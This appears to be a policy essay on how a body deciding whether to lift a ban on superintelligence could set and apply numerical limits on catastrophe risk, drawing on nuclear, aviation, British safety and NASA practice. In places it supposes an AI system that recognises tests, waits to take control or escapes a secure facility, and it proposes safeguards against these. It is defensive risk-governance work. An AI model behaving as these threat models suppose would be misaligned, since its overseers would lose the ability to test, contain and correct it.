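The formula does not by itself rule out an action just because nobody can prove it safe. For example, nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but Ord and colleagues argue that there is no plausible way for it to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. They may not cancel out for a new technology, which often has some imaginable route to disaster. The formula then gives a risk that people can compare with the benefits and with the risk of doing without the technology.

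Philosophers call a related worry "Pascal's mugging", after an imagined stranger who demands money by threatening an enormous but extremely unlikely harm. If any tiny probability of a huge harm counted, anyone could block a project by inventing a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that this worry hardly applies to AI, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

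Finally, Ord and colleagues apply their argument to itself. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety estimates at face value. The revised estimate for their example is then:

(0.9 × 1 in a billion) + (0.1 × 1 in a million) ≈ 1 in 10 million

That is still 100 times the original figure.

### Reporting ignorance without a single number

Suppose an argument puts the chance of catastrophe from an AI system at 1 in a million, and an assessor is 99% sure that the argument is sound. If it is flawed, the risk could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. An assessor who does not want to guess a value in that range can report the total risk as between about 1 in a million and about 1 in 100. This is called an interval probability. Its upper limit is the conservative choice, in the spirit of *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based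 Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), which starts from "the inevitability of uncertainty" about any safety claim.

A related approach uses two quantities called belief and plausibility. Lohn (2026) explains them with a six-sided die in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). You have seen only three of the die's faces, one with a star and two blank, and you want to know the chance of rolling a star.

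Belief is the strength of the evidence that a star will come up. You know of one star, so your belief is 1/6. Plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against a star. You know of only two blank faces, so the plausibility is 4/6. The gap of 3/6 is due to your ignorance about the other three faces.

To give a single probability, you have to assume something about the hidden faces. If stars are as common on them as on the faces you have seen, the probability is 1/3, which is Lohn's figure. If each hidden face is equally likely to have a star or be blank, it is 5/12. Both answers are reasonable, and they differ only because of the assumption.

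Lohn writes an assessment as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance. For the die, if rolling a star is the catastrophe, the numbers are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe, and how strong it is against one.

The answers could show what a disagreement is about. Lohn considers two groups of forecasters who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and 25%. Both groups might have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, if the sceptics had strong evidence against catastrophe and considered themselves 50% ignorant, while the worried group considered itself 99.8% ignorant. They would then disagree only about the evidence for safety. Nobody asked the forecasters these questions, so this is only a possible explanation.

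Here is how an assessor could report the evidence about the AI system in the earlier example:

| Method | Reported chance of catastrophe | What the decision-maker has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation at face value | 1 in a million | A limit |
| Single probability, guessing a 10% risk if the argument is flawed | About 1 in 1,000 | A limit |
| Interval | About 1 in a million to 1 in 100 | A limit, and which part of the interval to compare with it |
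| Belief and plausibility | Belief about 1 in a million, plausibility about 1 in 100 | A limit on plausibility, belief or both |

The last two rows contain the same numbers because there is only one body of evidence. The methods can give different answers when assessors combine evidence from several sources.

Lohn's method for turning the three numbers back into a probability is risky in a case like this. It leaves out ignorance and divides the certainty of catastrophe by the sum of the two certainties. Here that gives 1 in a million, the same as the face-value estimate, so the result doesn't reflect the 1% chance that the argument is flawed.

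### Combining experts who disagree

One expert might express 15% certainty of a catastrophe and another 20%. The combined result depends on what they mean by the remaining 85% and 80%, and on which rule the analyst uses. Where one expert's certainty of catastrophe conflicts with the other's certainty of safety, Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up what is left, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

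| What the experts mean by the remainder | Rule | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | Either | 32% | 100% |
| "There will be no catastrophe" | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| "There will be no catastrophe" | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If they have read the same papers, the rules count those papers twice, and Lohn suggests a method closer to averaging.

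Dempster's rule can also produce strange results when experts strongly disagree. Suppose one expert is 99% certain that a system will be harmless and another is 99% certain that it will cause extinction, while each gives the remaining 1% to a brief disruption. The rule discards everything they disagree about, so the combined estimate is that a brief disruption is certain. Lohn acknowledges that such paradoxes are an important shortcoming, but mainly argues that these methods help people think and communicate about risk, whether or not they are more accurate.

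### When a wide interval is enough

A cautious body could compare its limit with the upper end of the interval. In terms of belief and plausibility, this means requiring a minimum belief that the system is safe. Nešić et al. (2021) describe a similar rule for safety cases, in which assessors accept a claim once their calculated belief in it passes a preset threshold. The AI system in the example would pass a threshold of 95% but fail one of 99.9%.

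A strict version of this rule would block almost any technology about which little is known, so the objection about pencils also applies here. A body could be less strict by giving the upper end only 10% of the weight. In the example, that gives a risk of about 1 in 1,000, the same as guessing that the risk is 10% if the argument is flawed. The 10% is still a guess, but it is now part of the decision rule instead of the estimate, where the public may find it easier to see who made it.

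No such rule is needed if the whole interval lies on one side of the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 in a million. A body should refuse permission if the risk is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2, and can grant it if the risk is between 1 in a trillion and 1 in 10 million, provided the ends of the interval are trustworthy. If the interval runs from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100, the body could ask for more evidence. Work that lowered the upper end, such as an independent check of the main assumptions, would help more than a refined calculation that lowered the bottom end.

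We can sometimes choose between two sets of safeguards even when the interval for the risk is very wide. Suppose a system's risk is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10, and an extra safeguard would halve it. With the safeguard, the risk is between 1 in 2 million and 1 in 20. The two intervals overlap almost completely, but the safeguard makes the system safer wherever the true risk lies in the original range.

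## What numerical target could a ban-lifting body set, and how could it apply one?

A body deciding whether to lift a ban on superintelligence could defend limiting the chance of catastrophe to between about 1 in a million and 1 in 200 million per year, if it valued lives roughly as safety regulators do. Comparing a developer's estimate with that limit would not be enough, because the uncertainty in any such estimate would be far larger than the limit. The body would also need rules about how sure it has to be, who makes the estimates, and what a developer must do regardless of the estimate.

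### Limits that regulators already use

The American nuclear figures below come from *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) history of its targets. The aircraft figure comes from *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gives its limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. The last row is a 2012 recommendation from a European Science Foundation study group for missions that bring samples back from Mars.

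| Event | Maximum probability | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage, US reactor | 1 in 10,000 | reactor-year |
| Large early release of radioactivity, US reactor | 1 in 100,000 | reactor-year |
| Large release of radioactivity, US reactor | 1 in 1,000,000 | reactor-year |
| Prompt death from a reactor accident, average person within a mile | 0.1% of the risk from other accidents, or about 1 in 2 million | year |
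| Death from cancer caused by a reactor, average person within 10 miles | 0.1% of the risk from other causes, or about 1 in 500,000 | year |
| Any one failure condition that could kill several people on an airliner | about 1 in a billion | flight-hour |
| Death of a British worker from work | 1 in 1,000 | year |
| Death of a member of the British public from an industrial risk imposed on them | 1 in 10,000 | year |
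| Escape of one unsterilised particle of Martian material | 1 in 1,000,000 | mission |

The two 0.1% goals are the basis of the American nuclear figures. The NRC adopted them in 1986, reasoning that people living near a plant should then have no special concern about it. Engineers mostly work with the core damage and release figures, because they can calculate those without modelling the weather and the local population.

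An American nuclear plant gets its licence by complying with detailed regulations, and none of the numerical figures is a licensing condition. The NRC uses its safety goals mainly to judge whether those regulations are strict enough. In 1990 its commissioners noted that a sample of plants seemed to meet the health goals comfortably, but they thought the estimates too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. The commission later told its staff to state in the policy that the safety goals are "goals" and not limits.

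The aviation figure began as a target for the whole aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, aircraft systems were causing about four accidents per 10 million flight-hours, and regulators wanted fewer than one. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and divided the target equally among them. That gives each condition a limit of 1 in a billion per flight-hour.

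### Why copying one fails

The world has about 440 power reactors. If each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of core damage per year, there would be an accident about once every 23 years. Societies can survive accidents at that rate, and most core damage kills few people or none. If every such accident caused human extinction, humanity would have about a 1% chance of surviving a century.

The British limit of 1 in 10,000 per year is meant to protect one person from one source of danger. Applied to extinction, it would allow an average of 800,000 deaths a year across 8 billion people, and even a limit of 1 in a million would allow 8,000. Real industries also stay well below these ceilings. HSE reports that gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Britain in the late 1990s, and HSE still looked for cheap ways to prevent those deaths.

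A limit on individual risk also doesn't account for how many people are at risk together. A reactor near a city and one near a village face the same 0.1% goals, although an accident near the city could kill far more people. The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety pointed this out about the cancer goal in 1985. A body that used an individual limit for an event that would kill everyone at once would have the same problem on a much larger scale.

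The target's unit also matters, because total risk grows with the number of copies running. Suppose a body allowed each copy of an AI system a 1-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe per hour, which looks as strict as the aircraft rule. If a developer ran a million copies and their risks were independent, the average wait for a catastrophe would be 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

Finally, the body must be able to recognise the event whose probability it is limiting. NRC staff spent years trying to define a "large release" and gave up in 1993, after finding that any workable definition would make the 1-in-a-million guideline far stricter than the health goals it was meant to represent. "Permanent loss of human control" is at least as hard to define, since people might hand over decisions gradually and discover only later that they cannot take them back.

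### Limits based on existing risks

A ban-lifting body could set its limit at the extinction risk that would leave each person as safe as regulators already require. If everyone dies in a catastrophe, each person's risk of dying from it equals the probability of the catastrophe. The NRC's goal for prompt deaths therefore gives a limit of 1 in 2 million per year, or 4,000 expected deaths a year.

Many people think that one accident killing 1,000 is worse than 1,000 accidents killing one person each. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee proposed giving large accidents slightly more weight, with a coefficient of 1.2. Used as an exponent, this counts N deaths as N^1.2, so 1,000 deaths count as about 4,000. The deaths of 8 billion people would count about 96 times over:

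(8 billion)^1.2 ÷ 8 billion = (8 billion)^0.2 ≈ 96

Dividing the limit of 1 in 2 million by 96 gives about 1 in 190 million per year.

HSE also regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is more likely than 1 in 5,000 per year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covered major chemical hazards and has since been withdrawn, extends this rule to other death tolls by assuming that an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. For 8 billion deaths, the limit would be about 1 in 800 billion per year. But HSE devised the rule for chemical plants, and nobody intended it to cover the death of all humanity. The guidance also reported that research had questioned giving large accidents explicit extra weight, so regulators do not agree even on the modest coefficient of 1.2.

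A body could also set its limit by comparing AI with natural causes of extinction, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Our species has survived for about 200,000 years, which by the rule of three suggests a natural extinction risk below about 1 in 67,000 per year. The true figure is probably much lower. Toby Ord put natural existential risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century, or 1 in a million per year. If the body allowed AI to add no more than 1% to Ord's estimate, its limit would be 1 in 100 million per year.

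Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed the same figure. In comments published with the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index in December 2025, he asked AI companies for proof that they could reduce the annual risk of losing control to 1 in 100 million. He said this was in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors, but it is 100 times stricter than the NRC's guideline for a large release and 10,000 times stricter than its figure for core damage. The target may still be reasonable, because losing control of AI could be far worse than either event, but it has to be justified by the size of that harm rather than by nuclear practice.

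Natural risk is also an imperfect guide to how much AI risk people would accept. People have no choice about most natural risks, and they might reasonably refuse to add even 1% to them for a benefit they do not want. They might accept a larger increase if the AI system would help prevent pandemics or nuclear war, which are probably much more likely than an asteroid to destroy civilisation.

### Limits based on benefits

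Economists usually ask whether a risk's benefits justify taking it. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, applies this question to AI, using models in which AI speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. In one version, people would accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction. In versions where extra wealth adds less to well-being, they would accept only a much smaller chance, unless AI also helped them live longer.

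A simplified example shows why the answers differ so much. Suppose that people value a year of life at six times a year's income, and that superintelligence would either raise everyone's income permanently or kill everyone. The highest risk worth accepting is:

acceptable risk = gain in well-being ÷ (6 + gain in well-being)

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. Under the bounded utility function used here, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so the total gain can never exceed a fixed amount.

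| Income rises | Acceptable risk, logarithmic utility | Acceptable risk, bounded utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 28% | 13% |
| 1,000-fold | 54% | 14% |
| Without limit | approaches 100% | 14% |

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compared several scenarios in which AI takes over, some excellent for humanity and some fatal. They found that a planner acting for humanity would often choose not to build such a system if the risk of extinction could not be brought to zero. Only assuming unbounded utility could reverse that result, and even then the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk.

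All the acceptable risks in the table are at least 100,000 times higher than the nuclear-style limits. Part of the gap comes from the example's assumptions. The example assumes that only superintelligence would raise incomes, but economies would also grow without it, and a ban might still permit weaker AI that could do much of the same work, so only the extra benefits of lifting the ban should count. The example also counts only people who are alive today.

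In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom deliberately counted only people now alive. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive will eventually die unless somebody finds a way to prevent it. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the population. If superintelligence could prevent nearly all those deaths, a one-year delay would save lives on balance only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. Bostrom concluded that people should often accept even a high chance of catastrophe. In many of the cases he modelled, he favoured developing such a system quickly until it was nearly ready, then pausing briefly before full deployment.

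If future generations count equally, the same kind of calculation supports waiting longer. If humanity could otherwise flourish for 10 million years, a year's delay loses about one ten-millionth of that future, so it is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 10 million. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The two conclusions are compatible because they answer different moral questions, and a ban-lifting body cannot use engineering evidence to choose between those questions.

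A practical objection to using the higher figures is that a government that let a company take a 10% chance of killing everyone would impose that risk on billions of people who had not agreed to it, including people in other countries. HSE lets benefits justify a risk above its ceiling only for exceptional reasons. It also believes that society regards some consequences as too extreme to accept, however unlikely. A body that followed HSE would first set a ceiling to protect individuals, and weigh costs and benefits only below it.

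### Limits based on what the public wants

Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, held in 1986 that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond to them. A ban-lifting body could likewise publish a draft limit for comment, with the expected deaths and delayed benefits it would imply.

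The public may care about more than the number of deaths. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, HSE's consultation found support for licensing companies that run adventure activities, even though the historical risk of death was low. People expected a very high standard of care from anyone responsible for children. They might likewise accept less risk from AI companies than from nature, or from an industry whose workers choose to take its risks.

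The body should be wary of asking people directly for a number for acceptable risk. Public estimates of AI risk have differed by a factor of hundreds of thousands depending on how the question was worded, and answers about acceptable risk could be just as unstable. The body would probably learn more by asking people to choose between concrete options, such as waiting ten more years for a cure or accepting a stated extra risk now.

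Here are the limits from all these methods together:

| Method | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| Britain's ceiling for a risk imposed on one person | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| The NRC's goal for prompt deaths | 1 in 2 million per year |
| 1% of Ord's estimate of natural risk | 1 in 100 million per year |
| The NRC's goal, with extra weight for large accidents | 1 in 190 million per year |
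| HSE's rule for large accidents, extended to everyone | 1 in 800 billion per year |
| Benefits to people now alive, on the assumptions above | 13% or more, once |

The three middle rows are the easiest to defend. Of the others, the British ceiling implies about a 1% chance of extinction per century, HSE's extended rule depends on an extreme extrapolation, and the last row leaves out consent and future generations. But choosing between 1 in 2 million and 1 in 190 million is a value judgement, and an elected legislature has a better claim to make it than a panel of engineers.

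### Whether to use a number at all

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung set out the case for and against risk thresholds, which directly limit the probability of a harm. Most AI companies instead use capability thresholds, under which they add safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as help a novice make a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled, because they specify how much harm is acceptable instead of relying on a sign that harm might be possible. Their main worry is that nobody can estimate AI risks reliably enough to tell whether a system meets a risk threshold. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They also think regulators, rather than companies, should ultimately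 decide how much risk is acceptable.

That compromise is less useful to a ban-lifting body. A superintelligence would by definition exceed any capability threshold, so the body could not approve it by showing that it is too weak to be dangerous. The body would have to judge whether the safeguards and the system's own tendencies make the risk of catastrophe low enough.

A published limit can also distort the estimates that people compare with it. *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems* (Youngblood and Dezfuli, 2019) describes how analysts who must show that a system is safe tend to stop modelling once the answer looks good enough. When the NRC had the operators of every American nuclear plant look for weaknesses, it set no required core damage frequency, but for most plants the operators reported figures well below the one they thought it wanted. Those plants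 may really have been that safe. A developer hoping to release the world's most valuable product would have a much stronger motive to stop modelling early.

Youngblood and Dezfuli favour targets, although they call it "too simplistic" to compare an estimate with a threshold at face value. Developers can use a target to judge how rigorous their analysis has to be. People can also work backwards from it, asking what would have to be true for the system to meet it. Suppose a body sets a limit of 1 in 100 million per year and assumes that the AI system will try to escape. The safeguards must then have less than a 1-in-100-million chance of failing in a year against a determined and extremely capable opponent. Before anyone spends years calculating that chance, reviewers can see that no available test could support such a claim.

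### Rules for applying a limit

A body could start with the total risk it is willing to accept and divide it among years and systems. If it accepts a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe over a century, each year's share is 1 in a million. If it expects 20 permitted systems to be running at a time, each system's share is 1 in 20 million per year. Without such a budget, the body might approve many systems that each look safe but together carry too much risk. The NRC's advisory committee supported a similar principle for reactors, that no single issue or accident should take up more than about 10% of any numerical objective.

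The body then has to decide how to treat uncertainty. One option is to require a confidence level, for example 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 100,000. But this leaves a 5% chance that the risk is higher, without limiting how high. If the risk in those cases were 1 in 100, the overall probability of catastrophe would be:

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

That is 50 times the limit, even though the system meets the confidence requirement. The NRC avoids this problem by using the mean, which reflects unlikely but very bad cases because it averages over the whole range of possible risks. A ban-lifting body could require both a mean below the limit and high confidence in the result. The first requirement would protect against a small chance of a very high risk, and the second would stop the body from approving a system it knows almost nothing about.

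A ban-lifting body could allow for accidents missing from the analysis by adapting NASA's approach to spacecraft. *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety* (Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues, 2014) proposes subtracting a margin from the acceptable risk and requiring the calculated risk to be no greater than the remainder. If the acceptable risk is 10 in a million and the margin is 9 in a million, the developer has to show a calculated risk of no more than 1 in a million.

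They also make the organisation building the system responsible for showing that its calculated risk meets the requirement, and the organisation above it responsible for justifying the margin. For AI, the ban-lifting body would set the margin, so a developer could not shrink it to make a weak result pass.

NASA accepts more risk on a spacecraft's first flights than on later ones because it expects to learn from the early flights and improve the design. Copying this practice for superintelligence would be dangerous. NASA's extra risk falls on a few astronauts who volunteered for it, whereas everyone would bear the risk from superintelligence, and if the first deployment fails there may be no later ones. The risk limit should therefore be at least as strict for the first deployment as for any that follow.

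### Conditions that do not depend on the estimate

Regulators in other fields add requirements that a developer must meet even if its calculated risk is low. Under the FAA's rules, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable. For evacuation equipment such as emergency slides, the FAA requires particular design features or reliability tests instead of the usual probability of failure, because too many factors can lead to an evacuation. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) examined five industries, from nuclear power to finance, and found that all of them combined probabilities with firm requirements of this kind.

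A ban-lifting body could similarly require that no one person can disable the safeguards, that a system cannot alter the records of its own behaviour, and that people can cut its power without its cooperation. These conditions are easier to check than a probability of 1 in a million. But current AI systems are so opaque that it is hard to give firm guarantees about the systems themselves, which is why Touzet and colleagues call for research into AI that developers can prove to be safe.

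The NRC splits its targets so that a plant cannot rely on only one kind of protection. For some new reactor designs, it accepted a target that the containment building fail in no more than 1 in 10 core damage accidents. The advisory committee had argued for such a split in 1980 because sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures made it hard to show that melting fuel was much rarer than 1 in 10,000 per year. A ban-lifting body could set separate limits on the chance that a system tries to take control and the chance that it succeeds if it tries. The body should not simply multiply the two chances, because they are linked.

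British law also requires companies to keep reducing risk once it is below the limit. A company must adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, a principle known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). The withdrawn HSE guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggestion that companies near the upper limit should spend up to ten times the value of the benefit. If a safeguard reduced the yearly risk of extinction from 2 in a million to 1 in a million, it would prevent 8,000 expected deaths a year, worth about £13 billion, so a developer might have to spend up to £132 billion a year on it. On that reasoning, a developer that met the limit would still have to adopt almost any safeguard that worked.

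The conditions should also cover how the developer built the system. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI safety cases that concentrate on the decision to deploy. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, not just because it did not crash during tests. For AI, the body could require a developer to justify its training methods before it trains the system. This matters more if the finished system can recognise tests, because the body would then learn less by examining it.

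### Permission in stages

The body could lift the ban in stages. It could first let a developer train a system inside a secure facility, then let a few researchers use it there, and only later allow outside access. At each stage the developer would have to update its estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and the body could withdraw permission if it found a new kind of failure.

Staging limits the damage from failures that people can survive and correct. It protects less well against a system that waits for an opportunity to take control. A capable enough system might also escape from the secure facility and cause a catastrophe at the first stage. The body should therefore apply its limit before training begins as well as before release.

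Stages based on capability would help more than stages based only on the number of users. The body could permit a system slightly more capable than existing ones, require developers to predict how it will behave, and allow the next step only if the predictions were accurate. There would still be a jump to the first system able to take over, but it could be smaller.

### A dossier claiming 1 in a million

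Suppose a developer submits a dossier estimating a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe in the first year. The body's limit for that year is 1 in 100,000, which is more lenient than most of the limits derived above. At face value, the system passes, because the estimated risk is a tenth of the limit.

The body first adds the largest margin that NASA's analysts derived from past launch systems, which makes the total risk ten times the calculated risk. It then checks how wide the developer's range is and asks an independent team for its own estimate. Finally, it allows for the chance that the whole argument is flawed. Each of the last three rows in the table starts from the result with the margin included.

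| Check | Assumption | Chance of catastrophe | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face value | None | 1 in a million | Yes |
| Omitted scenarios | Total risk is ten times the calculated risk | 1 in 100,000 | Only just |
| Uncertain inputs | The upper end of the range is ten times the central estimate | 1 in 10,000 | No |
| Independent estimate | The second team calculates 1 in 10,000 before the margin | 1 in 2,000 on average | No |
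| Flawed argument | 1% chance of a flaw, which would mean a 10% risk | 1 in 1,000 | No |

The fourth row depends on the averaging rule. An ordinary average of the two teams' estimates gives 1 in 2,000, while a geometric mean gives 1 in 10,000. The body should choose its rule before it sees the estimates, or it will be under pressure to choose the one that gives the answer somebody wants. It should also ask why the teams disagree. If the second team included a way to escape that the first had missed, the body should give the first estimate little weight.

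The last row is the hardest for the developer to fix. Even if the calculated risk were zero, the body would need to be 99.99% sure the argument was sound for the total risk to fall to 1 in 100,000. With Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million, it would need to be 99.99999% sure. The developer would have to give the body independent reasons to trust the argument, or reasons to think catastrophe would be unlikely even if the argument failed.

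The dossier might also report thousands of tests without a failure. If the system recognised most of them as tests, they would add little support for the claim of 1 in a million, which would then depend almost entirely on the developer's reasoning.

On these assumptions, the body should refuse permission for release. It could still tell the developer which evidence would change the result most, and consider whether a weaker system under tighter restrictions could safely provide some of it. Somebody who thinks the assumptions are too pessimistic can substitute others. With a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw and a 1-in-1,000 risk if there is one, the last row falls to about 1 in 90,000, which is still just over the limit.

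### What current rules and bills contain

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has several of these elements. Companies that choose to sign it agree to analyse certain severe risks, including loss of control, and Touzet and colleagues note that the code explicitly calls for risk modelling. Signatories must also decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, add a safety margin for uncertainty, and generally bring in independent evaluators. A signatory should not release a model whose risks it judges unacceptable.

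However, the code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe. Each company defines its own criteria, may base them on capabilities, and can express its risk estimates in words instead of numbers. The code also doesn't set a required level of confidence or make companies wait for government permission before each release. It gives companies a procedure for applying a limit but lets them choose the limit, whereas Koessler and colleagues would ultimately have regulators choose it.

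The Sanders and Casar bill of September 2026 would go further in giving a government the power to stop development. But its sponsors' summary gives no probability, confidence level or margin for omitted risks, and describes no process for approving a superintelligence.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, an earlier bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, comes closer to a licensing system. It would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying their most advanced systems. The programme would gather evidence on the likelihood of serious incidents, including loss of control, but the bill sets no probability above which the government would refuse permission.

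Touzet and colleagues propose a fuller arrangement, in which developers would model the risks, independent experts would check that modeling, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. They leave policymakers to set the limits.
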